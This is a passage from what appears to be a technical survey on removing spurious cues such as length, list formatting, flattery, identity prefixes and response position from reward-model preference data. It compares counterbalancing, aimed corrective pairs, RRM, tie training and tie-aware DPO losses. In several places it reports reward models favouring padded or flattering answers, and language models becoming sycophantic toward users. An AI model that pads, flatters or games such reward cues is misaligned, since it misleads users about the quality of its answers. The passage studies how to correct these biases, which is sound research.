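| Add 60 pairs in which a padded rewrite loses | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Add 60 pairs in which the shorter has better content | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

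In each of the three new datasets, longer and shorter responses win equally often. But in the datasets made by dropping pairs or adding padded losers, the shorter response wins 80% of the pairs with equal content, so a model that judges content well will also learn to prefer brevity. The same imbalance caused the negative weight on length in the earlier linear example. Only the last method leaves length irrelevant when content is equal.

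The designer may want some preference for brevity, since padding wastes the reader's time. The risk is that the size of the preference depends on how many pairs it took to even out the totals rather than on how much people mind padding.

### Length balancing on real data

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried balancing three datasets by length. They grouped pairs by length difference in steps of 10 tokens, then dropped pairs until preferred responses were longer by a given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains conversations in which different instructions led a language model to write a better and a worse response. The correlation in the table is between length and score across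 eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Longer response wins | Correlation, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70.0% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80.0% → 73.1% |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the model trained on the balanced data was less accurate than choosing by word count. Evening out a 55.7% majority means dropping at least 11% of the pairs, which seems too few to explain a nine-point fall in accuracy. The original model had probably learned little apart from length. Singhal and colleagues found that its scores barely separated the two responses in most training pairs. Where it was confident, it mostly followed length, even when that led to the wrong answer.

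Balancing worked best on Stack. There, a language model trained by reinforcement learning with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, versus 257 with the ordinary reward model. Simulated judges preferred the balanced version's answers 57% of the time on Stack but only 44% of the time on RLCD.

The meaning of the remaining 0.62 correlation on RLCD is less clear. It could come from a length bias that balancing failed to remove. But if better RLCD responses do say more, a reward model that judged only content would also tend to score longer responses higher.

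*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work that found a more direct sign of overcorrection. Balancing length in the data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

### Adding responses that exaggerate the cue

Designers can write the missing pairs instead of searching for them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, after first measuring how much reward models and people disagreed about each.

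For each cue they used 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the cue, then rewrote the result to take the cue out again. They compared these two versions, so that traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Two measures then describe a model:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated answer.
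- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people and the model each choose the flattering answer half the time, but their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on about half of the pairs.

The four reward models in the study were all trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference pairs. They chose the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Average miscalibration over the five cues was 39.4%. General-purpose models acting as judges were especially biased toward flattery, choosing the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

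The imbalance in the training data did not predict which cues would cause the most miscalibration. Lists had a clear advantage in Skywork, the source of the 65.5% figure given earlier, but they caused the least miscalibration because people liked them too. Responses with jargon were preferred in only 54.4% of the pairs where just one response had it, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon tests.

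To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the cue, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference labels. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, and for lists and jargon they mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, and average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

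| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The intervals for both changes include zero, so the rises could be chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Before the correction, the reward models already chose the flattering answer less often than people did, and lists about as often, so pushing them further in the same direction could only increase the difference.

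The added pairs are also unbalanced, because the response with the cue is rejected in every one. They correct a model that favours the cue too strongly, but they can keep pushing it away from the cue after the excess is gone. The size of the shift depends on the number of pairs, the learning rate and the length of training. A designer should therefore measure human preferences first, skip any cue for which the model already matches them, and check the model's skew during training.

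For flattery, there may have been little to correct. The reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about 22% of the flattery pairs with a clear majority. Choosing at random would have produced 25%, so no reward model could match these labels closely.

Combining the corrections for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as applying them separately. The jointly trained models preferred the lengthened answer 45.2% of the time, still well above the human rate, and lost about 0.9% on RewardBench.

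Skywork already included an earlier set of corrective pairs, *OffsetBias* (2024), which has its own test of 160 items covering six weaknesses of AI judges. On that test, a Llama 3 judge with eight billion parameters scored 66.3% after training on ordinary preference data and 85.0% when that data also included the corrective pairs. Its score on the length items rose from 76.5% to 85.3%. The largest gain, from 34.6% to 92.3%, was on requests that refer to a text the user forgot to include. But reward models trained on a collection containing these pairs still preferred padded answers far more often than people did, so success on one set of length tests may not carry over to another.

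### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built pairs that vary length and content separately. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. Suppose A is the longer response and B the shorter. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes versions of A and B with the same meaning but a different length, such as an A′ that is as short as B. It also writes versions of the same length but with worse content, such as A″.
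2. A reference reward model compares the original pair, then repeats the comparison with the new lengths.
3. If changing the length reverses more than half of its choices, the method treats the original preference as length bias. This happened for 47% of the pairs.
4. For those pairs, the training data include B as the winner over A′, and A as the winner over A″.

The two responses in each of these training pairs are about the same length, so counting words does not help predict the label. But the third step is questionable. A may have won because its extra length held useful detail, and A′ may have lost some of that detail when it was shortened to match B. B would then be better than A′ without being better than A. A classifier checked that A′ kept A's meaning, but the judgment that B was better than A′ came from the reference model, not a person.

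Kim and colleagues tested their reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. The original reward model chose the shorter response 24.9% of the time, and full fine-tuning on the new data raised this to 49.3%. However, the new model averaged only 50.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and it was within three points of 50% in each of the four categories. The original model had scored 71.8% on chat and 33.4% on safety, perhaps because good chat answers tend to be long and good refusals short. These results suggest that the new model stopped relying on length but learned little to replace it.

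The language models trained with these reward models did better than that would suggest. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% with the original reward model to 37.2% with the corrected one, while the average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Shorter answers alone do not explain the gain, because a language model trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length and won only 12.2%. The corrected reward model may have been more useful for comparing answers from one language model than for the mixed pairs in RewardBench.

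### Cues that can be assigned at random

Changing a response's length usually changes its content a little, but some other cues can be added to any response without changing the rest of it. A designer can assign these cues at random, which balances them within every topic without a list of topics.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, studied short statements of identity placed before a response. They trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes to decide which response was better. Given two copies of the same response, one beginning with "I am a woman", the model chose the prefixed copy 98.8% of the time. Putting the statement before the worse response reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, from about 79%. Before training on Reddit data, models preferred different prefixes, but afterwards they all preferred the same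 ones, so the bias probably came from the data.

To remove the effect of prefixes, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair. Each copy kept the original label but had randomly chosen prefixes on its two responses. Prefixes then had much less effect on accuracy, and accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though less than training with statements about gender did.

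The retrained models still preferred a response with no prefix to the same response with one. This may matter less than it seems, because the win rate shows only which response scores higher. When two responses are otherwise identical, a tiny score difference due to the prefix can decide every comparison, even if it would hardly ever outweigh a difference in content.

A designer can randomise a user's opinion in the same way. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim before asking for the model's view, but the right answer depended only on whether the claim was true. The training data contained single answers for supervised fine-tuning,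 but the design carries over to preference pairs if the truthful response agrees with the user half the time.

The balance matters because a model could learn to contradict the user if agreeable responses always lose, as they do in the pairs Bharadwaj and colleagues added. In Wei and colleagues' data, always contradicting the user does no better than always agreeing.

The training made Google's Flan-PaLM models 4.7 to 10 percentage points less likely to repeat a user's view on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. Before training, the models also tended to accept obviously false sums when the user did. After training, all but the smallest model rejected them almost every time, although the training data contained no mathematics.

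Balancing removes a cue, but the model still needs something else to learn from, so these results depended on removing claims that the model could not judge without the user's opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers look random to it, and it may learn to answer at random. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums. The smallest model, with eight billion parameters, agreed with every false sum even with the filter. It may have guessed correctly during filtering, which would have left many claims it could not judge.

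### Should every predictive feature be balanced?

Researchers disagree about how far to take this. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language understanding no single feature should predict the label. Even "amazing" should not count as evidence of a positive film review, because its meaning depends on context such as negation or sarcasm. They propose a test for each feature, based on the share $\hat p$ of its $n$ appearances that have a given label and the share $p_0$ expected by chance:

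$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If the longer response wins 80 of 100 pairs, $z = 6$. If it wins 51% of 100,000 pairs, $z$ is about 6.3. The test therefore shows how sure one can be that an imbalance exists, but not whether it is large enough to matter. In a big dataset, almost every word will fail the test, even if its imbalance is small.

Gardner and colleagues also derive a guideline that small edits should change the label about half the time. Edits to BoolQ questions came close, changing the label at a median rate of 43% across words, and almost no word in the edited questions significantly predicted the answer. Edits to film reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. The proof assumes that edits to different features are independent, which they rarely are, so the researchers present the result only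 as a guideline.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) reply in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words does not balance combinations of words. In a training set with "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative, every word appears once with each label. A model can still memorise the four phrases and then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". The rule about length in coding and chat prompts also depends on a combination. Balancing every combination would leave the model nothing to learn, because the correct label itself depends on a combination of features.

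Schwartz and Stanovsky think that complete balance would be undesirable. People rely on defaults when the context is incomplete. For instance, they assume that someone who receives a gift is probably happy. A model without such defaults would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as links between gender and profession, which they want models to unlearn.

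The impossibility argument does not rule out counterbalancing a few named cues, because the designer leaves the intended features unbalanced and they still predict the winner. The practical limit is the number of groups to balance. Ten yes-or-no properties of the prompt produce 1,024 groups, so 10,000 pairs would provide about ten pairs per group.

The designer must still decide which features to balance, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that this can't be decided by counting. A feature is informative if it predicts the label in the data, while the label is invariant to the feature if changing the feature would leave the label the same.

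Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. Both "pizza" and "delicious" then predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" does not change whether a review is positive, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does, so only "pizza" is a cue to balance. A test of informativeness, which checks whether a feature predicts the label by itself, would flag both words. It can also miss features that matter. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the label. Similarly, if equal numbers of requests ask for the more formal and the less formal reply, formality does not predict the preferred reply by itself, even though it determines which reply fits each request. Eisenstein concludes that finding the harmful cues takes knowledge of the task.

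Many features do not fit neatly into either group. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious correlations in language tasks involve features that do affect the label in some contexts. List formatting is one such feature, because it helps when a user wants steps to follow but gets in the way when the user wants an argument.

### When length and structure are fair signs of quality

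Length is a fair sign of quality when the user asks for detail, or when the extra words contain evidence or explanation that the user needs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. In other settings, length is misleading. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that preferred responses were systematically longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

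*One Bias After Another* (2026) aims for a more precise target than overall balance, in which rewards do not depend on length when correctness is the same, so padding alone never makes a wrong answer beat a right one. School mathematics is suitable for testing this because one can shorten or lengthen a solution without making it wrong. A reward model could meet the target and still score long answers higher on average if they were more often correct.

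Human choices between answers of equal content can also provide a target. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people chose the lengthened answer about a third of the time. In the earlier example with 40 pairs of equal content, adding about 19 padded losers would produce that rate, and adding 60 would reduce it to a fifth. Pairs in which the shorter response has better content should then correct the remaining imbalance.

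An even split would probably be the wrong target for lists, because the reward models chose the list in 89.5% of tests, about as often as people did. The designer could instead set separate targets for prompts that call for a list and prompts that do not. Bharadwaj and colleagues already use a prompt to label whether the user wanted a list, explicitly or implicitly, so the same step could sort the pairs.

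## Ties and mismatched prompts

Developers cannot balance a cue that nobody has noticed, but they can reduce its effect by training on pairs of responses of equal quality. Any difference between the two scores must come from features that should not count, and training can shrink that difference without anyone knowing which features caused it. Finding such pairs is the hard part. RRM uses responses that are equally useless because they answer some other prompt, while tie training uses equally good responses to the same prompt.

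### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind built RRM (robust reward model) on a causal diagram of a preference label. The prompt and the two responses together determine a quality signal S, which is how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact signal A, which covers length, formatting, stock phrases and anything else a reader could detect without the prompt. Only S should influence the label, but when S and A are correlated, the labels don't reveal which one mattered.

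RRM separates the two signals by moving responses to prompts they were not written for:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice, so that each example gets two companion examples and can borrow their four responses.
2. Pair up all six responses under the example's own prompt. The original pair keeps its label.
3. When an on-topic response meets a borrowed one, label the on-topic response as the winner. This gives eight pairs. Even the original loser wins here, on the assumption that a response written for the prompt is at least acceptable.
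4. When two borrowed responses meet, label the pair a tie. This gives six pairs.

Under the question about Australia's capital, the paragraph about Sydney therefore beats a pasta recipe, and the pasta recipe ties with a sonnet.

The shuffling also balances cues that nobody has listed. Each response wins four of these comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. Any property of the response that stays the same across prompts, such as its length or opening phrase, therefore appears equally often on the winning and losing sides.

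That balance holds before filtering. Starting from about 700,000 preference pairs, the procedure produces 14 times as many new ones, most too easy to be much use in training. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2, the same cutoff that Crome uses. The final dataset had 2.4 million examples, so the model must have been that far off on roughly a third of the new pairs it scored. Filtering probably tilts the data against whatever that model favoured. Winners were longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the final data they were slightly shorter than losers on average.

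On RewardBench, RRM raised the average accuracy of a pairwise Gemma 2 9B model from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why reasoning did not improve but not why it got worse. It may also have got worse because fewer than a third of the final examples compare two answers to the same question. Most of the others only require the model to notice that an answer is off topic, which gives it little practice at finding a mistake in a proof.

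The gains were larger when the reward model was used to choose among a language model's answers or to train the language model. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval and average answer length in characters.

| Reward model | How it was used | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 answers | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 answers | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 answers | 40.5% | 2,992 |
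| RRM | Best of 64 answers | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Labels for DPO | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | Labels for DPO | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | Labels for DPO | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| RRM | Labels for DPO | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The ties contributed very little. Without them, the DPO model lost less than a point on AlpacaEval and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations (8.44 out of 10 without ties, 8.31 with them). Nearly all of the benefit came from pairs in which an on-topic response beats one borrowed from another prompt. Crome's unrelated-question ties helped more on difficult chat questions, perhaps because Crome had no other pairs that taught relevance.

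Liu and colleagues also planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data and to none of the losing ones. They then put the same phrase in front of a random share of candidate answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, because winners that open with the phrase also appear in the borrowed pairs as losers under other prompts.

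### The conditional shortcut

Liu and colleagues go further and state as a proposition that training on the combined data leaves no causal influence of A on the label. Their proof is that such an influence would contradict the labels of the new pairs. But the original pairs are still in the dataset, and in those the longer response still tends to win. The proof also concerns the labels, while a developer needs to know which rule a model learns from them.

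As with Crome's neutral pairs, a model can fit every new label and still choose by length when both responses are on topic. Suppose, as before, that the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs, and that length is unrelated to the label in the new pairs. The table gives the average loss of three rules.

| Rule | Two on-topic responses | On-topic against borrowed | Two borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
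| 1.39 points to the longer response | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 points for being on topic | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 points for being on topic, and 1.39 to the longer of two on-topic responses | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The last rule is a conditional shortcut, which a model applies only where doing so lowers the training loss. Its loss is at least as low as that of the other two rules on every kind of pair, so training on the new pairs does not push the model away from it. A pointwise model can learn it as easily as a pairwise one.

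The evidence on whether networks learn this rule is mixed. When RRM picked the best of eight answers, nearly all of the candidates were presumably on topic, yet its picks were 42% shorter than the ordinary model's. Some of the correction must therefore have carried over to on-topic answers, probably because using one length feature everywhere is easier to learn than switching it on and off. But in Srivastava and colleagues' test with much shorter correct answers, RRM did only about four points better than an ordinary reward model. They had trained it on a different dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

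A bigger problem is that mismatched pairs could strengthen cues that depend on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user or repeating words from the question. A pasta recipe can't agree with the opinion in a question about tax policy, so when it is paired with an on-topic response, only the winning response can agree with the user. Likewise, only the winning response repeats words from the question. Borrowing responses from similar prompts, as in Shen and colleagues' Contrast Instructions, would at least make word-matching less reliable, because the borrowed response would contain many of the same words.

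### Tie training

Tie training avoids the conditional shortcut by keeping both responses on topic. Moya and colleagues define a tie as two responses to one prompt that are equal in quality but differ in spurious features. One of their examples pairs "Excellent service, prime location" with the same words followed by a detailed list of amenities. The developer either picks the winner at random or adds the pair twice, once with each label, and then trains as usual. The conditional rule in the table above has a loss of 0.92 on such a pair, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores both responses equally.

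With both labels, the loss is the same expression as for a flipped pair whose criterion the model ignores. In their later paper on selecting ties, Moya and colleagues give its gradient with respect to the spurious weights:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

Here $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two responses, and $m$ is the margin it produces. Suppose a model scores the longer response 1.39 points higher, which gives it an 80% chance of winning. The label that favours the longer response raises the weight on length with a strength of 0.2, because the model already predicted that result. The opposite label lowers the weight with a strength of 0.8. On average, the two labels lower it with a strength of 0.3, which is $\tfrac12\tanh(0.69)$.

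At a margin of zero, both labels pull with a strength of 0.5 and cancel, so the tie stops changing the weights. Away from zero, the pull grows in proportion to small margins and levels off at 0.5 for large ones. If the model's weight on length is negative, the tie pulls it back up towards zero. The tie has no direct effect on the quality weight in either case, because the two responses are equal in quality.

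Giving each tied pair a single random label has the same average effect on the margins as including the pair with both labels. But a large network that sees each tie several times could memorise which response happened to win, and its margins would move away from zero. Including both labels prevents this, since no fixed score can satisfy two opposite labels.

In the earlier linear example, adding $t$ ties per ordinary pair, with the length difference in the ties also having an average square of 1, changes the weight on length to

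$$\theta_s = \frac{0.2}{0.36 + t}$$

The ties enlarge the denominator and leave the numerator alone, so they can shrink this weight but never reverse its sign.

| Share of ties in the training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 25% | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.06 |

At a share of 50%, contrast pairs and flipped pairs made the weight on length negative, while ties leave it positive. Ties raise the weight on quality towards 1, the value it would have if length were not an input to the model. They also reduce a bias against length. In the version of the example where winners and losers had the same average length, the weight on length was −2.22, and adding an equal number of ties brings it to −0.59.

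The effect of ties depends on both their number and the length difference within each one. While margins are small, doubling the length difference in each tie has the same effect as using four times as many ties.

### Cues that the ties do not vary

Ties can reduce the model's reliance on a cue that nobody has identified, but only if the responses in some tied pairs happen to differ in that cue. Ties that vary one cue can even make the model rely more on another. The table extends the linear example with a third feature, list formatting. All three features have the same average lead, and the correlation between any two is 0.8. The table shows the weights with no ties and with as many ties as ordinary pairs.

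| Ties | Quality | Length | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Differ only in length | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Differ in length and lists, independently | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Training on ties that differ only in length raises the model's weight on lists by about a third, because the model then uses lists for part of the prediction it used to base on length. Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce overall reliance on spurious features, but only under an extra assumption that excludes designs in which such transfer outweighs the reduction. A developer who rewrites answers to make ties should therefore change many things at once, including wording, order, tone, layout and length.

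The two responses also don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose the ties in the two-feature example also differ in quality, with an average squared difference of 0.1 and no relation to length. The random labels then slightly reduce the weight on quality too, and an equal number of ties gives a weight of 0.77 on quality and 0.19 on length. If the ties differ as much in quality as in length, both weights fall to 0.36 and the model is no better at telling quality from length than it was at the start. In Moya and colleagues' linear test with near-ties, where spurious features varied 50 times as much as intended ones, spurious weights still fell sharply.

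### Results with networks and hotels

With the spurious correlations reversed, the neural network's accuracy had stayed at 25% however many ordinary pairs it received. It rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training data. The improvement was small at first and grew with the amount of data. The network still used the spurious features, as it was 45 percentage points more accurate when they pointed to the better option than when they pointed to the worse one. Without ties, that gap was about 70 points.

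Moya and colleagues then added ties to the hotel data for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so that 30% of the training pairs were ties with random labels. Each tie paired two hotels with nearly equal scores on the formula that decided quality. In informative ties, a coin toss decided which hotel received the best value of every irrelevant detail, such as the newest building and the largest lobby, and which received the worst. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant details followed quality as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

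| Training data | Details as in training | Details uninformative | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties, 10% of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| Ties, 25% of them informative | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties improved accuracy on the reversed test by 23 percentage points without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. In a separate set of runs, making 10% of the data ties raised reversed accuracy by 11.4 points, just over half of the 22.3-point gain from making 50% of the data ties.

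The models trained with ties also saw more data and took more training steps, which could explain part of the improvement. Uninformative ties are a fair control for this because they add the same number of pairs, so the 10-point gap between 77% and 87% must come from the contrast in irrelevant details. The 13-point gain from 64% to 77% is harder to attribute, because random labels on near-equal hotels may discourage large weights of every kind.

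The experiment doesn't test the most attractive claim about ties, that they weaken cues nobody has listed. Moya and colleagues knew which details were irrelevant and set each one to an extreme. A direct test would vary only some of the details in the ties and measure reliance on the rest. The three-feature example suggests that the result would depend on how the details were correlated.

With informative ties and reversed details, the model was still right more often when the better hotel was option B (93%) than when it was option A (81%).

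### Slight preferences and aimed pairs

Labeling two nearly equal responses at random discards information, since a careful judge could work out which one is slightly better. The argument for doing so is that the better response will also tend to be slightly longer, so training on the judge's preference would preserve a little of the correlation between length and preference that a random label removes.

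In the linear example, this difference is too small to matter, and correctly labelled slight preferences are at least as good as ties. Suppose the winners of the close pairs lead by 0.1 in quality and by an average of 0.08 in length. Adding one such pair for each ordinary pair gives a weight of 0.15 on length, the same as adding ties to two decimal places, and a weight of 1.07 on quality, compared with 0.88 for ties.

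The stronger argument for random labels is that people will often mislabel close pairs in a consistent direction. When two responses are almost equal in quality, length or tone can easily decide the verdict. Suppose quality makes no difference in the close pairs and the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. The weight on length then falls only from 0.56 to 0.44. If the judge picks the longer response more than about 64% of the time, adding these pairs raises the weight. Random labels remove this bias and save the judge from having to choose between nearly equal responses.

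Another alternative is to target a particular cue with pairs in which the better response has less of it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did by padding the rejected responses. These pairs work faster than ties, particularly when the model relies only slightly on the cue. The table shows how strongly each method reduces the cue's weight, excluding the effect of any difference in quality.

| Margin due to the cue | Tie, both labels added together | Aimed pair |
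|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

At a large margin, ties and aimed pairs are nearly equal, though a tie with both labels uses two training examples and an aimed pair uses one. The top row shows why aimed pairs can overcorrect: they keep training the model against the cue after it has stopped using it. A developer could reasonably use aimed pairs against a severe known bias and ties for everything else.

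### A tie is only as good as the judge

Some readers of the work on tie training objected that the method assumes judges can tell when two responses are equally good, which is the hardest part. If judges can be fooled by an answer that looks good, they will also be fooled about ties, so two responses they rate as equal may differ in true quality.

In the linear example, suppose the judge unknowingly treats one unit of extra length as worth 0.3 units of quality. When this judge declares a tie, the longer response is actually worse by 0.3 units of quality for each unit of extra length. Adding an equal number of these ties reduces the weight on length from 0.56 to 0.31, whereas true ties would reduce it to 0.15. As more of the judge's ties are added, the weight on length settles at 0.3 times the weight on quality, matching the judge's own error, rather than falling to zero.

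Researchers who use tie training accept this limit because they intend ties to address the shortcuts a model learns from good labels, not to correct bad labels. They add that ties can still help when some judgements are more careful than others. Suppose a quick look decides the labels of most pairs, but a slow, careful check is possible for a few. Using the careful checks on ties pushes the model away from features that impress only a hurried reader. This cannot push the model beyond what the careful checks can detect, and it helps little if the quick and careful judgements share most of their errors.

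How much this matters depends on the task. A program can confirm that two pieces of code pass the same tests, and a teacher can confirm that two solutions reach the same answer by valid steps. For essays, advice or long research reports, nobody can independently establish that two responses are equal. Moya and colleagues call constructing ties at scale an open problem. They suggest rewriting answers to vary likely cues such as verbosity and style, or using responses from other prompts when no candidate cue is known. The second suggestion is RRM's method, so it brings back the conditional shortcut.

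### Losses that include ties as an outcome

Many preference datasets leave ties out. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses before running DPO. Ties can instead be kept and labeled as ties if the loss allows a third outcome. The Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss, but statisticians extended it to ties decades ago.

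A model by Rao and Kupper from 1967 assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. For a margin $m$, it gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Davidson's model from 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

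Chen and colleagues add both tie models to DPO. They set $\alpha = \ln 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equal responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time.

On a tie, both losses pull the margin to zero, as a pair of opposite labels does, but with different strengths. At a margin of 1.39, the pull is 0.49 with Rao and Kupper's model, 0.30 with opposite labels and 0.17 with Davidson's model. Both losses also change what the model learns from ordinary pairs. A margin of 2 gives the winner an 88% chance under Bradley–Terry but only 71% under Rao and Kupper's model, because some of the probability goes to a tie. Training therefore keeps pushing clear winners and losers further apart.

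Chen and colleagues tried the losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, a seven-billion-parameter model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they used the tied pairs in ordinary DPO, the translations got worse. With either new loss, the translations were as good as those from training on clear pairs alone, and the model stayed closer to its starting point.

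Chen and colleagues gave each tied pair a single label, with the higher BLEURT score winning, and did not try random or opposite labels. Ordinary DPO was therefore learning from slight preferences that were probably close to noise, so its poor result is not evidence against tie training.

Their measurements on new translation pairs show the effect of ties more clearly. The table shows the average margin on clear pairs and the standard deviation of the margin on tied pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$.

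| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, with tied pairs given one label | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao and Kupper's loss, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson's loss, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Without ties, the model preferred one of two equally good translations more strongly than it preferred, on average, a good translation over a bad one. Something other than measured quality determined those preferences. With either of the new losses, the average margin on clear pairs was more than twice the typical margin on ties. This fits the idea that ties remove unlisted cues, but Chen and colleagues did not identify the cues or test what happens when a correlation reverses. They also relied on BLEURT to judge which translations were equally good, so any bias in BLEURT could remain.

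The conference version, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. An explicit loss is a sensible choice for preference data with reliable tie labels. Opposite labels are simpler because they work with existing training code.

With either approach, ties can stop DPO from adding a new shortcut, but they do not remove one that the model already had. DPO measures margins relative to a frozen reference model, so a margin of zero means only that training has not changed the balance between two responses. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities on every tie. If the reference model is four times as likely to give a flattering answer as an equally good plain one, perfect training on that tie leaves the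 trained model four times as likely to do so. A separate reward model does not have this limitation, because its margin is zero only when both answers get the same score, regardless of the model's earlier preference.

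## Controlling the order of the two responses

Even after tie training, the hotel model was more accurate when the better hotel was option B, which is a sign of position bias. Developers can control position more cleanly than length or flattery because they can swap the two responses without changing either one, then update the label to match the new order.

### Flips and consistent accuracy

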